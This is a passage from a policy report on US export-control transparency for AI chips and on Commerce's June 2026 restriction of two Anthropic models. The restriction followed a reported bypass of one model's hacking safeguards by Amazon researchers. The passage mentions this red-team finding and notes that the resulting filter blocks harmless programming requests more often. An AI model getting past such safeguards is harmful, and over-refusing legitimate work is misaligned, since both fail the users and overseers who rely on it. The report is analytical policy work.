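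Shipping records would help show whether approved chips were delivered. Exporters file details of their shipments electronically, and H200s sold under the new policy must ship from the United States. But these filings are exempt from public disclosure unless the commerce secretary or a delegate decides otherwise, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Outsiders have to rely on what Nvidia tells its investors and what officials tell Congress.

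### The 2025 transparency law

Members of both parties had complained for years that BIS answered their questions about licensing slowly and vaguely. In December 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, including those on the Entity List. Congress responded with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025.

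The act requires an annual report on applications to export to a "covered entity". To count as one, a buyer must be located in a Country Group D:5 country, and must also be on either the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List, which names foreign organizations that BIS links to military use. For each application, BIS must report:

- who applied, and when
- a brief description of the item, with its ECCN and the reason for controlling it, if applicable
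- the end user's name and location
- the estimated value
- BIS's decision

The report must also give the date, place and result of any end-use checks, which the public version of the statistics leaves out. The report goes to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The confidentiality clause covers everything except the aggregate statistics, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish those. BIS must leave out information that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation.

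The law firm Akin Gump notes, in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), that the committees' leaders could already request all of this. BIS must now send it without being asked. That could be useful because a committee that doesn't know about a license is unlikely to ask for the file. A regular list would also let staff spot patterns, such as one seller repeatedly applying for licenses to export to the same customer.

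The first report was due by August 19, 2026. By early December, there was no public sign that BIS had delivered it. This is only weak evidence that BIS missed the deadline, because the committees could have received a confidential report without announcing it. The requirement is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", which BIS could cite to excuse a delay. Publishing the aggregate statistics would be an easy way to settle whether the report was delivered.

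### What the annual report misses

Even a complete, on-time report would omit most of the access described so far. For example, Tencent and Alibaba together received permission to buy 225,000 chips. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the act doesn't use that list, and neither company appears to be on BIS's two lists. If so, the report would omit the largest known licensed sales of AI chips to China, even though Congress required it out of concern about such sales.

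BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, but the company is based in Singapore, which is not in Country Group D:5, so the report would omit applications to sell to it. The report would also omit applications to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Smugglers don't apply for licenses, so smuggling could appear in the report only through a failed end-use check on a listed company.

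It is unclear how the act treats rented computing, which BIS began licensing only in November 2026. The act covers requests to export or transfer items to a covered entity. If a listed Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay with the data center's operator, and BIS could reasonably argue that no item went to a covered entity. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to the definition.

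The report also doesn't have to include is-informed letters. If a company receives a letter and applies for a license to sell to a covered entity, the report will include the application, but it will show nothing if the company stops selling instead. Congress could therefore receive a full list of BIS's licensing decisions without learning about restrictions that BIS imposed privately, such as the one on Anthropic's models.

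Hosted access, distillation and open-weight models are the hardest cases for disclosure. Nobody applies to BIS before opening an account with an AI developer or downloading published weights. The committees' right to request files doesn't help much, because it covers only information the government has obtained under the export regulations.

### How requests have worked in practice

On December 22, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks used their statutory right as ranking members of the two committees to request the H200 license files. They set a January 12 deadline and asked for a briefing before BIS approved any license, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025).

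The records arrived nearly two months late, and by then BIS had approved the first license. Nvidia made the approval public on February 25. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*, the two lawmakers said the information left them "more concerned than ever", but ECRA prevented them from publishing the details. Their power to request files got them the records, but too late to influence the decision.

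Warren made a more ambitious request, about foundries, in a July 2026 letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a front company to order possibly millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs a license unless they carry out certain checks. Warren argued that this presumption depended on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had stopped enforcing. If so, foundries could again make chips for a front company in a third country without a license.

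The letter asked for any is-informed letters or advisory opinions that BIS had sent to foundries, along with license data and the foundries' quarterly reports. It also asked for every draft of a guidance document that BIS posted in June. The file's name originally referred to the foundry rule, though the guidance didn't address the problem. BIS later changed the name without explanation.

These requests were well chosen because an outsider can read both rules and conclude that there is a gap, but only BIS's correspondence would show what it had told foundries to do. Warren set a deadline of August 7. Even if BIS sent everything, the public may never learn what it told foundries, since the confidentiality clause would cover most of the material.

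In a second letter, dated July 29 and also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked whether BIS still had enough staff to do its job. She wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its employees, that BIS had processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than its 2019 to 2023 average, and that it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. The 20% staff loss is for the whole department and doesn't show how many people BIS lost, a number Warren asked for in the letter.

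Warren also complained that the average processing time had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS's annual report gives 60 days for 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before the Trump administration took office. The stalled Entity List is better evidence of a change under that administration, since BIS added 465 entries in 2023. Warren's letter also requested BIS's annual report for 2024, which ECRA requires and she had apparently not received.

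Some of these questions probably fall outside the statutory right, which covers information obtained under the export regulations. That includes license applications, but not the number of people who have left BIS or an explanation of why licensing has slowed. BIS can decline to answer such questions more easily than it can withhold a license application.

Congress can also question the companies. In November 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Tim Teter voluntarily agreed to interviews with three House committees about Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). The committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped. The committee had an interest in making Huang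 look evasive, and a chief executive might not remember the totals for one customer. But federal agents had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, and the committee noted that Huang had 27 days to prepare.

The committees should be able to get these numbers without relying on Huang's memory. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, so BIS may well have them. BIS must keep sensitive details of an investigation out of the annual report, but the older right to request information has no such exception. The Justice Department could still object because it now leads the investigation, and evidence it gathered under its own powers may fall outside ECRA.

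### When a press release is a rule

Commerce announced in a press release in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent that announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it.

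Commerce argued that the press release was not a rule. It said it had only begun to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and had told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime. Agencies routinely do this because none can pursue every violation.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on May 12, accepted half of this argument. The planned rescission was not yet final, so Commerce didn't have to submit it. But Commerce's choice not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone and took effect immediately. GAO therefore concluded that this choice was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it before it took effect.

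The main dispute was over an exception for internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders. GAO had previously applied it to the Education Department's 12-month pause on penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, so only the timing of enforcement had changed. Commerce, by contrast, had effectively suspended the license requirements themselves. GAO also quoted Commerce's own prediction that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was internal.

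GAO had the better argument. BIS's own annual report lists the press release in its table of regulatory changes for the year, next to formal amendments to the EAR.

The decision had little practical force. GAO cannot make an agency submit a rule, and the law firm Pillsbury noted afterward that BIS had not submitted this one or indicated whether it would. President Trump could also have vetoed any resolution Congress passed to disapprove the policy. Still, a formal submission would have made Congress more likely to ask what the suspended rule had been doing. One effect of the suspension was the year of uncertainty over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

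Exporters also had reason to want a formal rule. Pillsbury warned that the license requirements remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the press release was therefore trusting this administration, and possibly the next one, not to enforce them. The rule's formal removal in November 2026 ended that risk for new sales but not necessarily for earlier ones.

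### Notice before the sale

Under current law, lawmakers usually learn about a license after BIS has issued it, if at all. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would require notice before BIS issues a license. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares this process to the way Congress oversees arms sales. The draft covered sales to adversaries of any AI chip at least as capable as the H20. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review and potentially block a license, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

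The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply to buyers located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate owner is in one, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill. It would therefore cover the Malaysian subsidiary that the 2025 transparency law misses. Tom's Hardware reported that an early version would also have ended existing licenses and denied new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy.

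The main advantage of this model is that a late notice would delay the sale, because BIS could not issue a license until the notice period had passed. Both the exporter and the administration would therefore have a reason to send the notice promptly. When BIS answered Warren and Meeks nearly two months late, by contrast, the sale went ahead while the lawmakers waited.

The power to block sales may be of limited use. If the review works as it does for arms sales, both houses would have to pass a resolution to stop a license, and the president could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which Congress would rarely manage in a dispute with the White House. But the 30-day review is long enough for Congress to hold a hearing or ask who owns the buyer.

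The review would add a month to companies' wait for a license, which already averages two months. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was among the bill's opponents. The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless advanced it in January 2026, and a Senate version followed in April.

As of December 8, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The negotiated text came out that day, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

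According to Faisal, the latest version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The 30-day review comes from earlier versions, and the negotiators may have changed it. Passage is also uncertain. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the Senate passed an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

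### The case for secrecy

A license application can contain a company's prices, customers and technical plans, and companies might tell BIS less if they expected competitors to read them. Senator Warren also made this argument in February 2025, when she tried to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, away from Commerce's files. Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Seeks to Block DOGE Access to Commerce Trade Secrets Export Licenses* (2025) reports that she worried companies could stop submitting data if Musk's businesses gained access to their secrets, and that China could hack a poorly protected copy.

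This is a good reason to protect product designs and prices, but a weaker one for hiding how many chips BIS has approved for China. The law on arms exports already makes this distinction. It keeps license applications confidential, but the government must generally disclose the countries, types and quantities of the weapons it licenses, according to the eCFR. It is hard to see why the default should be reversed for AI chips, where the government needs a special reason to release the same basic facts.

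The usual way to protect individual companies is to publish only totals, but this works less well for AI chips because so few companies sell them. A quarterly total for China would nearly reveal Nvidia's sales there. But Nvidia already reports its licensed sales to China to investors, so the additional harm would probably be small. Buyers may have more to lose, but BIS could leave out their names.

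Secrecy also protects intelligence. BIS may know from an intercepted message or an informant that a buyer is a front company, and explaining a denial could expose the source. In these cases BIS can give the committees a classified report. But lawmakers who attend classified briefings can't publicly explain what persuaded them, as with the two House chairmen's accusations against China in April 2026.

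The most persuasive argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help companies evade the controls. If BIS publishes the name of a front company while agents are still tracing its shipments, its owners can move the chips and set up another company. But secrecy also withholds the name from honest sellers. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after inspecting it. During those months, a supplier checking the public lists would have found nothing about it. BIS can warn individual suppliers by letter, but only those it knows about.

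Delayed disclosure would solve most of this problem, because the need for secrecy fades once the investigation ends or the chips have gone. For example, BIS could publish its private letters after a year, with an extension if an investigation was still open. It would have to justify the extension to the committees, because otherwise the delay could easily become permanent.

Some exporters worry even about disclosure to Congress. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer, told Export Compliance Daily that the 2025 transparency law could make companies more cautious about seeking licenses, because an application might lead to an investigation. A leak could damage a company's reputation before any court could help. Racco also expected BIS to take longer over applications it has to report. Supporters of the law might see some of this caution as a benefit, but it would be a drawback if companies gave up harmless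 sales, such as safety equipment for a listed company's factory.

The case for secrecy is strong for open investigations, intelligence sources and technical details, but weak for quarterly totals of chips approved, denied and shipped to each country.

### What each audience would need

Congress decides whether to change the law and how much money BIS gets, so its committees need individual license files, including denials and applications that BIS returned without a decision. They also need a list of is-informed letters, the results of end-use checks, and the government's estimate of smuggling. A classified estimate would still be useful if it explained its method. Most of all, the committees need this information early enough to act on it.

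Companies need to know what the rules require and which customers to avoid, but they don't need to see a competitor's license. BIS could publish its advisory opinions with the names removed, so that the answer to one company's question would help the others. If it had done so after May 2025, sellers would have had a clearer idea of whether selling to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary required a license. BIS could also help companies by warning them about suspicious addresses and shipping routes, even when it isn't ready to put a buyer on the Entity List.

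The most useful figures for researchers and the public would be the number of chips BIS approved and the number sellers delivered, by country and quarter. Mast's release showed why both are necessary, because it covered only approvals.

Better data on end-use checks would also improve smuggling estimates such as Epoch AI's. If BIS checked a random sample of data centers in Southeast Asia and reported how many chips were missing, without naming the sites, researchers could estimate how many chips disappear from them without having to guess how often smugglers get caught. The estimate would still miss chips that never reached a declared site and missing chips that were replaced with borrowed ones for the inspection.

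## What happened when two AI models were restricted by private letter?

In June 2026, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models through an is-informed letter to the company, so it did not have to explain the decision to the public. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from three letters that reporters obtained, Anthropic's statements and one congressional hearing.

### Eighteen days in June

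Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use, and its filters blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defending important software.

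Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That person had an obvious reason to say so, and no law required approval.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire,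 Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking access from foreign countries wouldn't have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

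Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on June 26. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed Mythos's license requirement for approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organizations included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

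Fable stayed offline for five days after Mythos returned. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but Commerce could name every organization that would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. According to Semafor, officials had also worried that some of the original Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, had close links to China.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day.

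### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

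Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give government evaluators early access to a new model and its safeguards when the model is a major advance in an area that matters for national security. It would also tell officials about significant safeguard failures, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. By then it had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

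Outsiders can't tell which of these promises the government demanded and which Anthropic would have made anyway. Some of them extend testing arrangements that were already nearly two years old. The promise about future models is the most significant, because Commerce used a restriction on two existing models to get it.

### Two accounts of a safeguard failure

Both sides agree that a tester got past one of Fable's safeguards. The tester was a team of researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

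David Sacks, who had by then left his job as the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said the failure gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

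Anthropic considered the failure narrow and minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night the letter arrived, said that other public models could do the same things without anyone having to bypass a safeguard. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

The public evidence on how serious the failure was favors Anthropic. The company later named the weaker models on which it had reproduced the results, including some from its competitors. The experts who signed the open letter supported its position, and the government published no evidence. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may have seen something they couldn't discuss.

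It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Reuters' source said the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day the letter came. If that was the first contact about the problem, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond. If officials raised it earlier in the week, Sacks's version is more plausible.

Many observers suspected a different motive for the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, found the order hard to reconcile with the administration's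 willingness to sell advanced chips to China. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

Retaliation may have played a part, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. On June 26, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, though it had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. Still, the government only made a request of OpenAI, while the order it gave Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

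### The two laws in the letter

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, and neither one clearly supports a restriction on every foreign person.

One was a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports for "military-intelligence" purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those countries' military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this concern. But it finds no precedent for using the provision to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay on the case in Harvard Law Review, says the letter did not explain which military-intelligence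 uses the models made possible.

The government could reply that online access is easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada, and Anthropic itself had complained in February about thousands of fraudulent accounts. This is a reasonable argument for covering more than the named countries, but it is less convincing when the customer is a Canadian hospital that Anthropic could identify and check. Taken to its limit, the argument would also let BIS use a rule about a few countries to restrict almost any online product everywhere.

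The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide restriction better because it isn't tied to military intelligence in particular countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Commerce may have skipped a required step, however. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process. They read the same section of the law as requiring that process before Commerce can identify a technology for control. Commerce had given no public notice. Its best answer is probably that interim controls exist so that it can act before a slow process finishes.

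Both provisions also require an item to export. The EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use something else. If the models count as technology, the letter should identify what they are required for, and Mayer Brown notes that it doesn't. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights of some models, but not the running models.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

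Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable a question. The question goes to a server in the United States, where the model produces an answer that is sent back to Toronto. Commerce needed to show that this exchange exports the model, either by sending it out of the country or by releasing its technology to a foreign person.

The model plainly hasn't left the country. Its weights stay on the server, and the engineer receives only text.

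Whether Anthropic has "released" anything is less clear. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Glancing at an item doesn't necessarily reveal anything controlled about it, and "theoretical or potential access" isn't enough. The engineer in Toronto never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release.

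At the end of June, when Mayer Brown published its analysis, BIS's website still carried older opinions on cloud services saying that remote use of software generally isn't an export. BIS could change its mind, but in the meantime other companies were reading official guidance that seemed to contradict the letter to Anthropic.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein infer from this that BIS lacked the power. The inference isn't very strong, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. In November BIS restricted some remote computing without waiting for the act, though it did so by controlling the use of chips, which were already controlled.

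The letter had a stronger legal basis for restricting some of Anthropic's employees. A foreign researcher in California who works directly with the weights can see the technology itself, so giving that person access is probably a deemed export. But Rozenshtein observes that restricting these employees could also keep away people Anthropic needed to fix the safeguard. They were among the first people Commerce exempted.

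### The government's best arguments

The government's strongest argument is that Fable's answers may themselves be controlled technology, a possibility Rozenshtein raises. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user that information, the answer may be controlled much as it would be if an American engineer sent it by email. This argument avoids the difficulty about "release", since the user does receive the answer.

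Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. It adds that the answers the letter was meant to prevent didn't exist yet when it arrived, so Commerce was again restricting potential access.

The second reply seems too quick, because export controls normally apply before an export takes place. The main problem is that the ban covers the whole model, while almost all of Fable's answers have nothing to do with controlled items. This theory therefore supports the ban only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the few answers that do involve them. The legal case then depends on how serious the safeguard failure was, which the two sides disputed.

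The government has another argument, based on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, then access to the model eventually gives away part of the technology. Anthropic would have had trouble dismissing this argument because it had accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one. The comparison has a weakness, since BIS chose to exempt object code and might choose differently for AI models. But BIS would have to change its published definitions to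 do that, and the letter didn't change them.

Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, far more than a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet would ask. The risk of distillation is therefore a reason to control bulk use by suspicious accounts.

Anthropic had a further but seemingly weaker defense, because the EAR don't apply to software that its owner has published. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" because so many people could use Fable, but those people couldn't obtain a copy of the model, as they could with a downloadable program.

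The administration might instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under which the Treasury Department runs financial sanctions. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA protects "informational materials" from such controls, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Under the regulations as they stood in June, an ordinary prompt and its answer were probably not an export. The government has a stronger case when an answer contains controlled information or when employees have access to the weights, but no court has ruled on any of these questions.

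### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This was a sensible argument because ECRA exempts BIS's export control work from the usual law on challenging agencies, so a plaintiff has a better chance of showing that the agency lacked a power than that it used the power badly.

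Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers announced on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). This could easily happen again with another letter. A customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once the service is back, and a developer that wants its model released will usually do better by negotiating than by suing the department that has to approve it. Commerce can therefore use this power several times before any judge rules on it.

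### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. The hearing was supposed to be about BIS's budget.

Kessler said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the restriction and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order took a model away from users worldwide, but it therefore got less outside scrutiny than a license application for one batch of chips might have.

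Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

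CAISI's assessment might show whether the government's own experts supported the restriction. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on June 12, its experts may not have supported the restriction. But they may have reached that view only during the negotiations, or have been more worried about what the model could do once someone got past the safeguards.

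At the hearing, Kessler called the episode a step toward objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, since the president's June 2 executive order on AI set up only a voluntary process for reviewing models. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The possibility of such limits puts pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary process.

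### What outsiders could learn

The public learned what the order said because reporters obtained copies. Readers could work out from them which laws Commerce relied on and, in general terms, what officials feared. Commerce itself explained little. In a post on X announcing the end of the controls, Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

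None of this shows whether a foreign military had used either model or tried to. Lutnick named a risk in his letter but gave no public evidence for it, so nobody outside the government can say whether the shutdown kept anything from an adversary. The shutdown may even have helped Chinese developers. Five senators wrote in an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the stock price of a Chinese AI laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the suspension. Stock prices move for many reasons, but some customers would understandably want a supplier whose models Washington can't suspend.

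Members of Congress were still asking for basic facts five weeks after the controls ended. The four House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions, including when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide to restore access. They asked for answers by June 26. In August, the senators asked what standards the administration used, which legal powers it claimed, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how the administration records changes that it informally tells developers to make.

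None of these nine lawmakers leads either of the two committees that can demand BIS's files. Gregory Meeks does, as the ranking member of House Foreign Affairs, and he complained at the July hearing that major policy was being made in private letters. He could request the correspondence with Anthropic but couldn't release it alone. He might not be able to get CAISI's assessment, because the right to request files covers only information that the government obtained under the export regulations.

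Other developers learned that a single report of a safeguard failure could take a product off the market within hours, but not how serious the failure has to be. Developers therefore have a reason to discourage outsiders from testing their models, or to ask them to keep quiet about what they find, although such testing is one of the main ways to discover weaknesses. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of these failures, but Commerce doesn't have to use it.

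## Why is an AI capability hard to define in a regulation?

In June, Commerce avoided defining a capability by naming two models. Its letter required a license for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as Harvard Law Review quotes it, so nobody had to decide whether Fable counted as a dangerous model. But a list of names doesn't cover the next model, or a competitor's. A public rule has to describe what it covers, and BIS had little precedent for writing one. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

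### What an entry on the control list has to do

Because exporters classify their own products, a workable definition has to depend on facts the seller has before the product ships. The entry for AI chips mostly meets this standard, since two engineers who calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications will get the same number.

Courts also need competent laboratories to agree on whether a model passes a threshold. A willful violation of export controls is a crime, and judges can refuse to enforce a criminal law so vague that a reasonable seller couldn't have known what it prohibited. If two competent laboratories can test the same model and disagree, a prosecutor will have trouble proving that the exporter knew the model passed.

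Besides being clear, the entry has to single out what makes the item dangerous. "Any program with more than a million lines of code" is a clear definition, but it would be useless because length doesn't make a program dangerous. The entry should also be hard to avoid through a small redesign like the one Nvidia used for the A800.

### The 2018 notice on emerging technologies

Congress gave Commerce the job of writing such definitions for new technologies in section 1758 of ECRA, the section that Lutnick later cited in the letter to Anthropic. It covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, the government must take three things into account before it controls one:

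- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how a control might affect its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread to foreign countries

Congress didn't specify how much weight each factor should get, or what should happen when they conflict.

BIS began by requesting comments, before drafting any rule, in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, published in the Federal Register on November 19, 2018. It asked for criteria to identify technologies that matter for weapons, intelligence collection or terrorism but weren't yet on the control list. AI was one of the categories, and BIS's examples included neural networks, computer vision and speech processing.

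These categories are fields of research. An exporter could easily have told whether a product used a neural network, but that would have revealed almost nothing about the danger, because by 2018 neural networks were already used to sort holiday photographs and filter spam. CM Trade Law's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control* (2018) calls the categories broad and explains that a definition could also have affected investment. Foreign investors might have had to declare any stake in a company that worked on a listed technology, and listing "neural networks" would have covered a large part of the software industry.

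So many people asked for more time to comment that BIS moved the deadline from December 19 to January 10, 2019. Technology companies, trade associations and universities objected mainly that the AI category was too broad. They argued that foreign researchers already had most of this technology, that much of it was public, and that licensing would push research and skilled people out of the United States. Because of the deemed export rule, a general control could also have required licenses for foreign engineers in the United States working on harmless unpublished technology, such as a photo filter.

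BIS never turned the AI category into a general control, probably in large part because of section 1758. The commenters' objections closely match the section's three factors, and "neural networks" fares poorly on all three. BIS couldn't have shown that a license requirement would keep China from obtaining methods that Chinese researchers were already publishing.

### The 2020 control on satellite image software

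BIS's next attempt was much narrower. On January 6, 2020, it began requiring a license to export one kind of AI software to any country except Canada.

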